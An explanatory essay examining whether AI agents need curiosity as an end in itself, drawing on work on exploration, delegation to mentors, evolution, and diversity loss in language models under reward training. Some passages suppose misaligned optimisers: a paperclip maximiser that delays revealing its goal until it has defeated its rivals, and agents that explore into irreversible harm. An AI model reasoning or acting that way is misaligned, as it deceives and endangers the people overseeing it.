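The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed giving a learning program an extra reward for curiosity. A simple version would reward prediction errors, which would send the program where its model was bad. But some things stay unpredictable however long the program studies them. *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma* (Peterson and Verstynen, 2022) mentions that Schmidhuber saw an advantage in basing the reward on how fast the errors change instead of how large they are. A program rewarded for learning progress stops seeking out both what it has mastered and what it can't get better at predicting.

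People seem to be sensitive to learning progress too. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let participants explore several environments freely and found that participants were more likely to stay in one while they were making more progress there.

Learning progress fades even faster than information gain. After n tosses of the coin, the agent predicts worse than someone who knows the true rate by about 1/(2n) on the same logarithmic scale. One more toss reduces this gap by about 1/(2n²), or 0.00005 after 100 tosses.

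### Rewarding surprise

Another of Orseau's designs seeks entropy. It scores each observation by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to that observation beforehand, so it prefers observations it considers unlikely. In a world without chance, this is equivalent to seeking information, because only ignorance can make an observation surprising. In a world with chance, the agent can also score by observing random events that teach it nothing. For example, each toss of a coin it knows to be fair scores ln 2, or about 0.69, but gives it no information.

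Researchers call the result the noisy-television problem. Suppose the agent finds a television that shows one of 1,000 images at random every second. Each image has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so each is worth a surprise of about 6.9. Even if the agent knows this, it can still do better by watching the television than by inspecting the factory. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that noise distracts an entropy-seeking agent from working out which environment it is in.

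*AIXIjs* (2017) places agents in a simulated grid with a source of random signals next to their starting square. Two entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched the noise constantly. An agent that sought information gain ignored the noise because the signals didn't change what it believed about the rest of the grid.

The information seeker is less immune to the television if it doesn't know how often each image appears. It then has 999 frequencies to learn, compared with one for a coin, and in the long run its expected gain from another look is about 999/(2n), where n is the number of looks so far. It would need about a million looks before another one taught it as little as another toss of a coin it had already tossed 1,000 times. It would eventually lose interest, but it could spend a very long time on a harmless television first.

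Surprise nevertheless seems to be the kind of motive Kunnas needs, since it can persist after the agent's model becomes perfect. But it then persists only where the world is random, and the agent has nothing left to learn there.

An agent can also be rewarded for novelty, which *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* defines by how often the agent has visited a situation, so that more familiar situations are worth less. A room's novelty is about 0.69 if it accounts for half of the agent's visits, and about 6.9 if it accounts for one in 1,000. This reward keeps sending the agent back to places it has neglected, which would help it notice a change. But if every image on the television counts as a separate situation, a novelty seeker may get stuck there too. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual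 Information* says that designers often have to limit the reward for extreme errors or emphasise learning progress to prevent this. People are partly protected because they tend to prefer moderate novelty to the most extreme.

### Rewarding the act of exploring

Designers could prevent exploration from decaying by rewarding exploration itself, for example by making the agent value spending 1 per cent of its time on experiments. The agent would then keep experimenting whatever it learned, but the reward wouldn't direct its experiments at hazards.

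An optimiser that values both exploration and paperclips will choose the experiments that use up the fewest paperclips. If tossing a coin counts as an experiment, it can satisfy its value for exploration by tossing a coin for 1 per cent of the time. The extra goal in Kunnas's example, "ExplorationCapacity", has a further loophole, because the optimiser could build a laboratory and never use it. The designers would have to specify which experiments are worth doing, and to do that they would need to know roughly where the hazards are.

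They could instead make the agent choose its experiments at random, so that it might find something its model leaves out. But random exploration is very unlikely to find anything that takes several steps to reach. In the world with two buttons, suppose the agent presses a random button in 1 per cent of rounds and otherwise presses "up". Its chance of pressing "down" in any round is 0.005, so its chance of doing so 29 times in a row is about 1 in 10^67.

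The rate of exploration matters as well as its aim. Suppose a warning sign is visible only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. An agent that explores with probability 1/t in round t will explore infinitely often, but it has about a 29 per cent chance of never seeing the sign. An agent that explores at a fixed rate of 1 per cent is certain to see it eventually, but has only about a 17 per cent chance of seeing it by round 1,000,000.

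### Information and reward as separate goals

Peterson and Verstynen argue that the conflict between exploring and exploiting arises only because researchers assume that both serve the same goal. They propose treating curiosity and reward as independent and equally important. Their agent pursues information when it is worth more than reward, and reward otherwise. A simplified version compares only the latest value of each.

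Peterson and Verstynen tested a strategy whose exploration was driven by curiosity, never by reward, against other strategies on several bandit problems. It usually did about as well or slightly better. Its clearest advantage came when the best machine's payoffs fell for the first 20 rounds before recovering. Strategies that explored only for reward did little better than chance, whereas the curiosity-driven one kept exploring long enough to discover the recovery. Its performance also varied less across 1,000 random parameter settings.

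These results are good evidence that curiosity can help an agent that would otherwise judge too quickly, but they don't show that curiosity lasts for ever. The agent stops exploring something once the information from it falls below a boredom threshold. If the threshold is 0.005, the agent will be bored with the coin after about 100 tosses. The preprint describes finding the right level of boredom as an unsolved problem. Another design, BayesExp, lowers its threshold over time, so even a very small expected gain can eventually justify a burst of exploration.

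The comparison between information and reward also depends on their units. In the shop with two prices, the old price earns 0.5 per customer, while all the information about whether the new price is good amounts to at most 0.69. If the owner follows Peterson and Verstynen's rule with these numbers, the old price is worth more after two customers. Unless she starts with a much higher value for curiosity, she may never try the new price, although a pure optimiser would. If she multiplied the value of information by 100, she would try it.

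The two goals are also less separate than they look. Peterson and Verstynen's agent maximises a single total, in which each round counts for its information or its reward, whichever is larger. Kunnas's objection to combined goals therefore applies to it as well.

### Kunnas's objection to a weighted sum

In *The Brittle Superintelligence*, Kunnas considers an optimiser whose goal is 0.9 times its paperclips plus 0.1 times its exploration capacity. He says this "is still one function" and that the optimiser will become confident in one way of maximising it. For example, it might learn to spend 12 per cent of its resources on exploring in some contexts and 8 per cent in others. It would be unable to respond if the right shares suddenly changed, or if paperclips and exploration both turned out to be the wrong goals. Adding more goals to the sum would only move this lock-in to a higher level.

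His own premises, though, imply that a weighted sum can stop exploration from decaying to zero. In the earlier example, exploring adds an expected 100u to the agent's utility and subtracts 2, so the agent stops when its uncertainty, u, falls to 0.02. If each round of exploring also has a terminal value of 3, the gain is 100u + 3, which is always more than 2, so the agent never stops. If the terminal value is only 1, the agent stops at 0.01. A large enough terminal value therefore keeps the agent exploring, as long as it is attached to the activity and not to the information gained, which shrinks along with u.

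The lock-in Kunnas describes here is therefore a different problem. The optimiser is still exploring, but it may be exploring badly or have the wrong goal. Exploring badly is a real danger, for the reasons that apply to any fixed budget. The complaint that its goal is wrong is harder to understand, because an optimiser judges everything by its goal. If it discovered that humans disliked paperclips, it wouldn't conclude that paperclips were the wrong thing to make.

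Kunnas is right that a terminal value for exploration doesn't guarantee useful exploration, but this undermines his own proposal. He writes elsewhere in the essay that designers must build resilience into an AI system's terminal objectives from the start. He also says that a stable system needs four "virtues", including expanding the range of possibilities and testing beliefs against reality, and that a system with only some of them will degenerate. So he doesn't think valuing exploration as an end is enough. At most he can claim it is necessary, but a constraint that the optimiser can't remove would also keep it exploring.

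### Several optimisers instead of one

His alternative is "a polity of optimizers", in which several agents each pursue one value under rules that prevent any one approach from taking over. One agent might make paperclips while another explores.

These agents are all still pure optimisers, so Kunnas's argument should apply to each of them. The paperclip maker would stop exploring, and the explorer would become confident in one way of exploring. Kunnas relies on the rules to stop the whole group from settling into one approach, and he accepts that diversity wouldn't last without them. If one member of a group produces 10^45 paperclips an hour and another produces 10^44, a group that wants only paperclips will shift its resources to the first until the second has none.

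Reserving a tenth of all resources for the explorer would have much the same effect as making a single optimiser spend a tenth of its resources on exploring. Someone still has to choose the share and decide what counts as exploring. Kunnas wants an authorised process to be able to amend the rules, but whoever runs it will need to judge how much exploration is worthwhile, and could become overconfident in the same way.

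The agents might also undo the separation by making deals. The paperclip maker could offer the explorer materials in return for choosing experiments that don't interrupt production. If the agents share the same beliefs and keep trading until neither can gain unless the other loses, then under standard economic assumptions they will together act as if maximising a weighted sum of their goals, which is the arrangement Kunnas rejected.

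A better argument for several agents is that they can have different models. Suppose each of ten agents has an even chance of leaving a particular hazard out of its model. If their omissions are independent, the chance that all ten leave it out is about 1 in 1,000. The benefit disappears if they all learned from the same data and have the same gaps. The agents don't need different goals, though, so ten paperclip makers with different models would do just as well.

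### An agent that tries everything

Wanting to explore can also be dangerous. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, which combines AIXI's pursuit of reward with a separate drive for information. At each step, Inq considers "expeditions" of every length and works out which would teach it most. The more information it expects to gain from an expedition, the more likely it is to follow it, up to a limit of 1 in 2 for a one-step expedition and 1 in 1,100 for a ten-step one. It also decides again at every step whether to continue, so it rarely completes a long expedition.

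Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq's expected reward approaches the best available from its position in every computable environment, as long as it doesn't become more and more far-sighted. This is called strong asymptotic optimality, and AIXI fails to reach even the weaker version. Inq's choices have to be partly random, because Lattimore and Hutter had shown that an agent whose actions follow a fixed rule must eventually stop exploring, and so can't meet the stronger standard. A random agent can let its chance of exploring go to zero and still explore infinitely often. For example, if it explores with probability 1/t in round t, it explores on average about 14 times in its first million rounds and 28 times in its first trillion.

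Inq's probability of exploring also approaches zero as it learns, because its prior contains only a finite amount of uncertainty and so leaves it only a finite amount to learn.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, the same three researchers prove that an agent that explores thoroughly enough to meet the stronger standard will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated. By "incapacitated" they mean that it no longer has any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself, like a prisoner in a padded cell. They assume that the agent can't find a way to get almost the maximum reward for ever.

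Suppose the agent has pressed a red button ten times and decides never to press it again. Some computable world looks the same up to this point, but an eleventh press there brings the maximum reward forever. An agent that has to do well in every computable world can't ignore this one, so it has to press the button again. The same is true after the eleventh press and every later one. The agent must therefore keep trying every course of action it keeps getting the chance to try. If each attempt at a dangerous action has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most 0.99^n, which goes to zero as n grows.

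One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't think it was likely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing a great opportunity. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would eventually have jumped to find out.

The more often the agent explores, the sooner it is likely to take a fatal action. Suppose one exploratory action in 1,000 is fatal. The table compares an agent that explores in 1 per cent of rounds with one that explores with probability 1/t in round t.

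| Rounds | Chance of survival, fixed rate of 1% | Chance of survival, rate of 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| 100,000 | 37% | 98.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 98.6% |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | effectively 0 | 97.2% |

Both agents are certain to die eventually, but the second has an even chance of lasting about 10^301 rounds. The theorem alone is therefore no reason for an agent that explores very rarely to worry. Exploring at a fixed rate is much more dangerous, and is closest to the permanent exploration budget Kunnas wants.

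An optimiser that never explores and has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per round of dying from a hazard it hasn't modelled has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million rounds. The agent with the fixed rate has about a 0.005 per cent chance, even if its first experiment removes that hazard completely. Exploring makes an agent safer only if the experiments are less dangerous than the hazards they reveal.

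The theorem applies to agents that must do well in every computable world, but an agent can be curious without meeting that standard. An information seeker that looks far enough ahead has a reason to stay alive, because it can't learn anything once it's destroyed. If it expects to gain 20 units of information over the rest of its life, it will refuse an experiment that offers 0.5 units and has a 10 per cent chance of killing it. But this caution makes it vulnerable to false fears, like the optimiser that wouldn't open its machinery.

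### Letting someone else explore

One way to reduce the danger is to let someone who knows the environment choose the experiments. Mentee, the agent in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat*, pursues reward by itself but hands control to a mentor to explore. It is more likely to do this when it expects to learn more. In the long run, Mentee gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and its chance of handing over control goes to zero.

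The researchers tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than Inq, two other asymptotically optimal agents and the mentor. Inq and the other two agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps.

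The guarantee covers only Mentee's exploration. Mentee could still walk into a trap while pursuing reward because it had drawn the wrong conclusion from what it had seen. It is also not guaranteed to find a method the mentor never tries. The paper notes that a mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, without knowing they are dangerous. The mentor's avoidance protects Mentee from hazards neither of them has thought of by keeping Mentee out of unfamiliar territory rather than having it search there.

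Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple example of why some outside help is necessary. In one world, action A gives a reward of 1 in every round, while action B leads to a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever. In another world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't find out without risking the trap, so every learning method fails badly in at least one of them. Kosoy adds that methods designed to learn in general enough environments will eventually enter every trap they encounter.

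In Kosoy's proposal, the agent can delegate an action to an advisor and watch what happens. The advisor never enters a trap and has at least some small chance of choosing the best long-term action. The agent chooses an action itself only if, under every hypothesis it still considers plausible, the advisor might have chosen the same action. In the example, it would let the advisor choose first. If the advisor chose A, the agent would know that A was safe.

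Kosoy proves that a sufficiently patient agent of this kind gets close to the best possible reward while needing relatively little help. If the agent looks 10,000 times further ahead, the limit on the share of reward it loses falls to about a tenth of its previous value, and it asks for help only about ten times as often. However, the proof covers a finite list of hypotheses, all of which assume the advisor is trustworthy. The agent also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls too low, which could include the true one. If the advisor doesn't know about a trap either, delegating may not reveal it.

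### Testing where mistakes are harmless

Designers can also let the agent explore in a simulation, as they already do with self-driving cars, or allow it to take only actions it can probably reverse. Suppose they first test every exploratory action on a small scale, and this catches 99 per cent of the fatal ones without harm. The agent that explores in 1 per cent of rounds then has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a million rounds, up from 0.005 per cent.

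But a simulation can leave out details of the physical world, as Kosoy also warns, and small physical trials can miss dangers that appear only at full scale. When physicists built the first nuclear reactor in 1942, they added uranium and graphite in layers and measured how the number of neutrons rose to predict when the chain reaction would sustain itself. They could do this safely because they already knew about chain reactions and had instruments to count neutrons. Someone who had never heard of chain reactions could have built most of the same reactor without noticing any warning.

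## Whether evolution, training and competition favour curiosity as an end in itself

People and many other animals investigate new things even when they have no particular use for what they might learn. It would be odd for evolution to have given them this curiosity if exploring as a means to an end were enough, so agents without it may do worse. In that case, training and competition might favour AI systems that value exploration for its own sake.

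### Doing without curiosity

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deny that every intelligent agent needs to be curious. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an agent that takes no delight in discovery can still investigate when it calculates that the information is likely to be useful, just as a chess player can protect her pawns without being fond of them.

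The value of information is harder to calculate when nobody can foresee what the information would be good for. Suppose someone notices an odd patch of dirt, digs out of curiosity and finds treasure. An agent that calculates the value of information would seem to have no reason to dig. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it can learn from experience which types of oddity tend to be worth investigating. It might always look into a strange squawk from the bathroom, but dig up discoloured ground only when digging is easy.

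For example, suppose the agent has a record of 1,000 digs, three of which turned up something worth 500 units of resources. A dig is then worth 1.5 units on average, so the agent should dig if that uses up 1 unit but not if it uses up 2. This partly answers Kunnas's claim that an optimiser can't value a search for things outside its own concepts, because the agent can value a dig without knowing what is buried. But like other estimates based on past surprises, this one may leave out the rarest and largest.

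Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that human curiosity directs people well towards useful knowledge. People were satisfied for centuries with the idea that Thor threw lightning bolts, and students often find the real physics of lightning dull, although it is much more useful. An agent that calculated the value of information could redirect its attention as soon as a new science appeared, whereas human interests have not had time to evolve in response.

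They accept that exploration of this kind can end. They imagine a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that controls a billion galaxies and wants to eat the tastiest cheesecake it can. It might use up one galaxy over a million years trying every plausible recipe, then keep making the best one for ever. They consider this strategy optimal for such an agent, and add that by then it would have tried every technology with the slightest chance of helping.

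Exploration declines here, as Kunnas predicts, but no collapse follows. The agent has an enormous research budget, although its model still determines which technologies seem to have a chance of helping. The plan also assumes that nothing important changes after the first million years. If the machines that make the cheesecake could develop hidden faults, the agent would have the same reason for continuing to inspect them as the optimiser has for inspecting the underground pipe.

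### What a drive does for a limited learner

An agent can replace curiosity with calculation only if it can do the calculation, and a program at the start of its training can't. Suppose designers want a program to finish the video game Minecraft, which requires a long sequence of gathering materials and making tools. If they reward it only for finishing, it will hardly ever get a reward to learn from. With 20 steps to complete in order, and a 1 in 10 chance of getting each one right, an untrained program would finish once in 10^20 attempts. If the designers also reward each new step, and the program can repeat any step it has been rewarded for, it needs about ten attempts per step, or 200 in total. In practice, designers reward such programs for exploring and for collecting new resources.

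So a program rewarded partly for exploring can be better at finishing the game than one rewarded only for finishing it. Evolution may have favoured curiosity for a similar reason. An animal that cared only about leaving descendants would have to work out which actions lead to them, and a kitten can't do this. Hunger, fear and curiosity guide it without that calculation.

A drive can also reflect evidence from far more than one lifetime. Suppose each dig uses up 1 unit and one dig in 5,000 finds something worth 10,000 units, so a dig returns 2 units on average. An animal that digs 500 times in its life has a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing, in which case it would learn from experience that digging is a waste of effort. But a million digs by its ancestors would have included about 200 finds, and the animals that enjoyed digging would have left more offspring. Natural selection also reflects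 fatal accidents, which the animals that die in them cannot learn from.

An agent could hold the same evidence as a belief instead of a taste. If it started with the record of a million digs, it would value a dig at 2, and 500 failures would hardly change its estimate. Genes can probably make an activity enjoyable more easily than they can give an animal a table of statistics, but the designers of an AI system can give it the table.

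Animals also have less use for curiosity when they can't benefit from what they learn, which may be why the young are usually more curious than the old. A kitten has to play because it can't inherit an adult cat's hunting skill, but a robot cat could run a copy of a fully trained program and might not need to play. A large group of robots could explore without any of them being curious. Each would act on one theory, without doubting it, until it succeeded or was destroyed, and the others would learn from the result.

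These arguments suggest that a drive helps most when the learner plans badly. Kunnas's optimiser has a nearly perfect model, so it wouldn't need a drive to make up for bad planning, but it might still have one left over from its training. *If Anyone Builds It* allows that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own desires to investigate things, although they probably wouldn't resemble human curiosity.

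Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI might well replace a drive to explore with a more efficient calculation. If exploring is only a habit that gets in the way of the AI's goals, the AI has good reason to remove it. But if the AI values exploring as an end, it will judge the change by its current goals, which include exploring, as the realistic agents studied by Everitt and colleagues do. So it will give up the drive only if the benefit to its other goals outweighs the loss of exploring.

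### How evolution copes with the unforeseen

Kunnas values curiosity mainly as protection against unknown unknowns, which living things seem to cope with better than machines do. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual theory of reinforcement learning leaves such surprises out. Designers train a program on a fixed range of situations and assume it will meet the same range afterwards. To make it withstand changes, they normally have to specify in advance what might change.

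Even training a program to learn new tasks doesn't necessarily make it explore for unknown unknowns. If the tasks all come from a fixed range, the best policy after enough training is to identify which familiar kind of task the program has been given and apply a solution it has already learned. The program then explores only to resolve known unknowns, and it has had no practice with tasks outside that range.

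Training can also remove protection that an agent would otherwise have. Lehman and colleagues give the example of an aeroplane that performs slightly better in normal conditions with only enough fuel to reach its destination. A program trained only on flights that went to plan would learn not to carry a reserve, because the extra fuel added weight and was never used. If the destination airport then closed, the aeroplane would need that reserve, and curiosity would not replace it.

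By contrast, zebra mussels from Europe reached the Great Lakes of North America in the ballast tanks of ships in the late 1980s and spread rapidly, although they had evolved elsewhere. Lehman and colleagues attribute this kind of robustness to four features of evolution:

- It keeps producing a wide variety of organisms.
- Over long periods, it eliminates those that can't cope with what happens.
- Each species' adaptations create new problems for other species, which tests them in ways that nothing in their past did.
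- Any part of an organism can change, including how it learns.

None of this requires evolution to value exploration, either as an end or as a means, because evolution has no goals. Mutations occur whether or not they are useful. Life as a whole is also more robust than individual species, most of which have died out. The mussels are a well-known success, but ships have carried many other species to places where they didn't survive.

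Suppose each of 1,000 varieties of an organism has a 10 per cent chance of surviving some disaster, independently of the others. About 100 will survive, and the chance that all of them die is less than 1 in 10^45. With only one variety, the chance of extinction would be 90 per cent. This is good support for Kunnas's view that a system should keep diverse methods. It is weaker support for his view that an agent must value exploration as an end, since an optimiser could vary its factories as insurance. The insurance fails if the disaster affects every variety in the same way.

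Lehman and colleagues suggest machine learning could borrow this approach by constantly generating different solutions and testing them on problems nobody had anticipated. But while evolution can lose 900 varieties out of 1,000 and continue with the rest, someone responsible for a single irreplaceable system would need to run the tests on something less valuable.

### Subjects who keep adjusting after they have learned a task

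If evolution gave animals a lasting drive to explore, they should sometimes depart from a strategy even after learning that it works. Dragoi, Sugihara and colleagues (2025), in *Global to local influences on temporal expectation in marmosets and humans*, studied how three people and two marmosets (small monkeys) judge time. According to Orenstein's (2025) summary for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the researchers worked, an image appeared on a screen for a length of time that varied within a limited range. The subjects had to respond as soon as it disappeared, but not before. The people clicked a mouse, and the marmosets tapped a tablet and got juice if they succeeded.

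All five learned to react faster the longer the image had been on the screen. This is sensible. If an image is equally likely to last one, two or three seconds, for instance, its chance of disappearing at the next opportunity rises from one third at the start to one half after one second and 100% after two.

But the previous trial still influenced them. They reacted slightly faster after a short image and slightly more slowly after a long one, although the length of one image did not predict the length of the next. Mriganka Sur, the senior researcher, offers two explanations. The rules of a task may change, so occasionally departing from the best strategy could reveal that it needs adjusting. A better solution than the one already found may also exist, which is why people try new foods when they already have favourites.

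Both explanations make the behaviour instrumental. It may not even be exploration, because on a successful trial the subjects saw how long the image lasted, no matter how quickly they then reacted. They could therefore find out whether the durations had changed without giving anything up. At most, reacting at a different speed might have taught them how fast they could react without responding too soon.

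A simpler explanation is that they gave extra weight to recent trials in case the durations changed. Suppose a subject predicts each duration from a running average in which the latest trial always counts for 10 per cent. If the durations never change, her average squared error is only about 5 per cent higher than if she knew the true average. If the true average changes after 1,000 trials, her estimate moves 88 per cent of the way to the new value in the next 20, compared with only 2 per cent if she had weighted every trial equally. A pure optimiser that wasn't sure the task would stay the same might therefore do what the subjects did.

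In 2023, Sur's laboratory reported a result that is closer to exploration. Mice that had learned the rules of a different task still occasionally departed from the winning strategy, which lost them rewards. We can't tell from the lost rewards alone whether the mice enjoyed variety, suspected that the rules would change or just weren't paying attention.

### Whether competition favours agents that want to learn

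Competition could favour a drive to learn even if an isolated agent would do just as well without one. This bears on the orthogonality thesis, which Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* defines as the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents can have any kind of goal. A stronger form adds that creating such an agent is no harder than achieving its goal. If an alien offered people a million dollars for every paperclip, they would have no special difficulty working out how to make many, and they would presumably do whatever research helped.

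*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could exist but argues that it would probably lose to agents that pursue intelligence directly. The maximiser would have to preserve its idea of a paperclip while its understanding of physics changed completely. It would also have to keep paperclips as its final goal after discovering that the goal was an accident of its training, and reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. Its rivals would have none of these constraints and could use all their resources to become more capable.

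But the maximiser can do the same until it has won. Suppose two agents' resources grow at the same rate, but one uses up 0.1 per cent of its resources on paperclips in every period. After 10,000 periods, the other will have about 22,000 times as much. A patient maximiser would foresee this and make no paperclips until the competition was over. The essay grants that an agent can pursue science and resources as means, but doubts that this motive would survive as the agent's concepts changed and it met unknown unknowns. The motive might not survive, but storing a description of a paperclip takes hardly any resources, and the maximiser doesn't need to interpret the description until production starts.

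The same calculation counts against valuing exploration as an end. An agent that used 0.1 per cent of its resources each period on enjoyable experiments that gained it nothing would also fall behind by a factor of 22,000. Competition favours agents that explore the right amount, whatever their motive. A drive to explore is an advantage if agents without it explore too little, but a disadvantage if they already explore the right amount. The essay's favoured goal is also greater intelligence, which isn't the same as exploration, because an agent that wanted only to be more intelligent would stop any experiment that didn't make it so.

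Some critics doubt that competition even favours intelligence. One commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* mentions ants, which are very successful because they suit their surroundings. Large numbers of simple programs that copied themselves with few resources and changed quickly might similarly outcompete a few very intelligent ones. Thinking uses energy, so selection tends to remove any intelligence that doesn't bring enough benefit to make up for the energy it uses. In the worst case, the winners might be locust-like machines just clever enough to spread through space and consume what they find.

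The essay replies that ants aren't competing with humans for control of the future, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. It adds that intelligence can bring in more energy than it uses, as it has for humans. These replies show that intelligence sometimes wins, but not that wanting it as an end is the reason.

Other critics say the argument doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about which minds are possible, not which are likely to win. They also point out that people keep most of their goals when their picture of the world changes. For example, physics students don't usually lose their taste in art when they learn quantum mechanics. A superintelligence might go through much larger changes, though, and some people's values do change when they gain or lose a religion.

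Competition also stops if one agent defeats all the others, as Kunnas's optimiser does. The essay argues that the winner would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully model. If so, a victorious paperclip maximiser would have a lasting instrumental reason to learn. This counts against Kunnas, but it also weakens the essay's case that the maximiser would be at a disadvantage.

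The essay lists several findings that would count against it, such as agents that aim at intelligence regularly losing to agents with narrow goals in complex environments, or AI systems keeping the exact goals they were trained on as their concepts change. Experiments that test for these would be useful, since the essay relies mostly on analogies with evolution and human history.

### Kodak and Nokia

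Companies compete too, and Kunnas offers Kodak and Nokia as examples of successful optimisers that failed when their world changed. The Kodak engineer Steven Sasson built an early digital camera in 1975, but the company kept relying on film and filed for bankruptcy in 2012. Nokia was the world's largest maker of mobile phones when Apple released the iPhone in 2007. Nokia fell behind in smartphones and sold its phone business to Microsoft in 2014.

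Kodak and Nokia both kept exploring. Kodak invested heavily in digital photography and became one of the largest sellers of digital cameras in the United States, and Nokia had developed touchscreen prototypes before the iPhone appeared. Digital cameras and touchscreens weren't unknown unknowns to them. They struggled to act on what they had found, partly because it threatened businesses that were still very profitable. A company that valued research for its own sake could have made the same mistake.

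The organisational theorist James March published a better model for Kunnas's argument in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). He represented the world as a list of facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. Every member of an organisation has a belief, or no opinion, about each fact, and so does the organisation's official code. Members gradually adopt the code's beliefs, while the code moves towards the beliefs of the members who are more accurate than it is.

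Eventually everyone agrees with the code and learning stops, even if some of the shared beliefs are false. March found that the organisation ends up with more accurate beliefs if its members adopt the code slowly, because the code then has longer to learn from those who disagree with it. If the facts keep changing, an organisation with permanent staff becomes less and less accurate. Moderate staff turnover helps to prevent this. Newcomers know less on average than the people they replace, but their beliefs don't all come from the code.

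The organisation in March's model becomes confident without becoming accurate, which is when Kunnas's argument works best. March also argued that organisations in general tend to neglect exploration because its benefits are less certain and take longer to arrive than those of exploitation. But no one in his model values exploration as an end in itself. Managers who understood the model could train new staff more slowly, or hire more outsiders, purely to increase profits.

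Kodak and Nokia would be weak evidence even if they had stopped exploring, because Kunnas chose them knowing that they had failed. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 large companies cut back on exploration, and that 10 per cent of companies fail whether or not they cut back. Fifty companies would still cut back and then fail, so anyone looking for examples could easily find two. To show that cutting back is dangerous, Kunnas would need to compare the failure rates of the two groups. He would also need to count the companies that failed because they put too much into new products that nobody wanted.

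Fujifilm faced the same collapse in demand for film as Kodak, but survived by using its knowledge of chemistry to expand into other products, including cosmetics and films for flat-screen displays. It could do this for purely commercial reasons.

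## Whether language models explore less as they are trained

Kunnas chose Kodak and Nokia after they had failed, but he also makes a prediction that researchers can test without hindsight. They can train a language model on one narrow kind of task and compare it with a copy saved before the training. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 do something close to this.

### The prediction

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token at random according to probabilities it calculates from the text so far. A base model has learned these probabilities only by predicting existing text. Developers then often apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or reward training for short. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

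In *The Brittle Superintelligence*, Kunnas predicts that a model trained heavily on a narrow objective will try fewer distinct strategies, even while its scores on familiar problems improve. He wants researchers to sort solutions by method, not wording, and to look for the effect even at a high temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices more random. In his made-up example, a base model solves a coding problem by dynamic programming 70 per cent of the time, by recursion 20 per cent, by a greedy method 8 per cent and by something new 2 per cent. After training, it uses dynamic programming 98 per cent of the time and recursion 2 per cent.

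Kunnas also expects the trained model to be worse at switching strategies. If strategy A works on 95 per cent of the training problems, the trained model should keep using A on new problems that only strategy B can solve, whereas the base model should switch to B more readily. The trained model should also explore less when its output expresses uncertainty. If trained models got better at standard problems without getting worse at those that need B, Kunnas would accept that his trap doesn't apply to current language models.

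### Counting strategies

The closest test of the first part is *EliteReplay* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026), which trained a small model to turn questions into database queries, using 5,000 questions and several versions of reward training. It then sampled 128 queries per question and sorted the correct ones by structure. For example, a query that joins two tables counts as a different strategy from one that filters through a nested query.

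The base model's first attempt was right 25.3 per cent of the time, and training raised this to between 52 and 56 per cent. But models trained with the four existing methods kept only 34 to 39 per cent of the correct strategies the base model had used. They sometimes settled on a strategy the base model had rarely chosen.

Some of this loss is an artefact of sampling. If the base model uses a strategy once in 128 attempts on average, a second batch of 128 attempts from the same model has a 63 per cent chance of including it. Sampling can't explain all of the loss, though, because the fifth method, which Moussa and colleagues designed to preserve strategies, kept 62 per cent under the same test.

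Their method first uses the base model to build an archive of correct solutions, with at most one for each kind of approach. During training, the model also practises reproducing the archived solutions, with a weight of only 5 per cent in the update. Its first-attempt accuracy improved about as much as with the other methods, and in samples of up to 64 queries it produced at least as many distinct correct strategies as the base model. That comparison favours a more accurate model, since wrong queries don't count. Still, it shows that a small part of the training update can be enough to keep old methods, much as the optimiser can keep a manufacturing method it no longer uses by storing the plans.

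The archive preserved only part of the base model's variety. Some questions have two reasonable readings. For example, "employees of a department" may or may not include former employees. In 128 attempts, the base model produced correct queries for both readings on 37 per cent of such questions. The model with the archive did so on 27 per cent, and the best of the others on 14.2 per cent.

Both reward training and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, can narrow a model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces the loss through several stages and finds that on a set of school mathematics problems, one stage of reward training removed 37 per cent of the base model's diversity. Supervised fine-tuning could remove more. It doesn't reward success, so a model can narrow without the growing success that Kunnas thinks causes the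 problem. The trained models also used varied wording for answers that meant the same thing, so Kunnas is right that researchers shouldn't count differences in wording.

### Success within many attempts

Most studies measure something less direct, called pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

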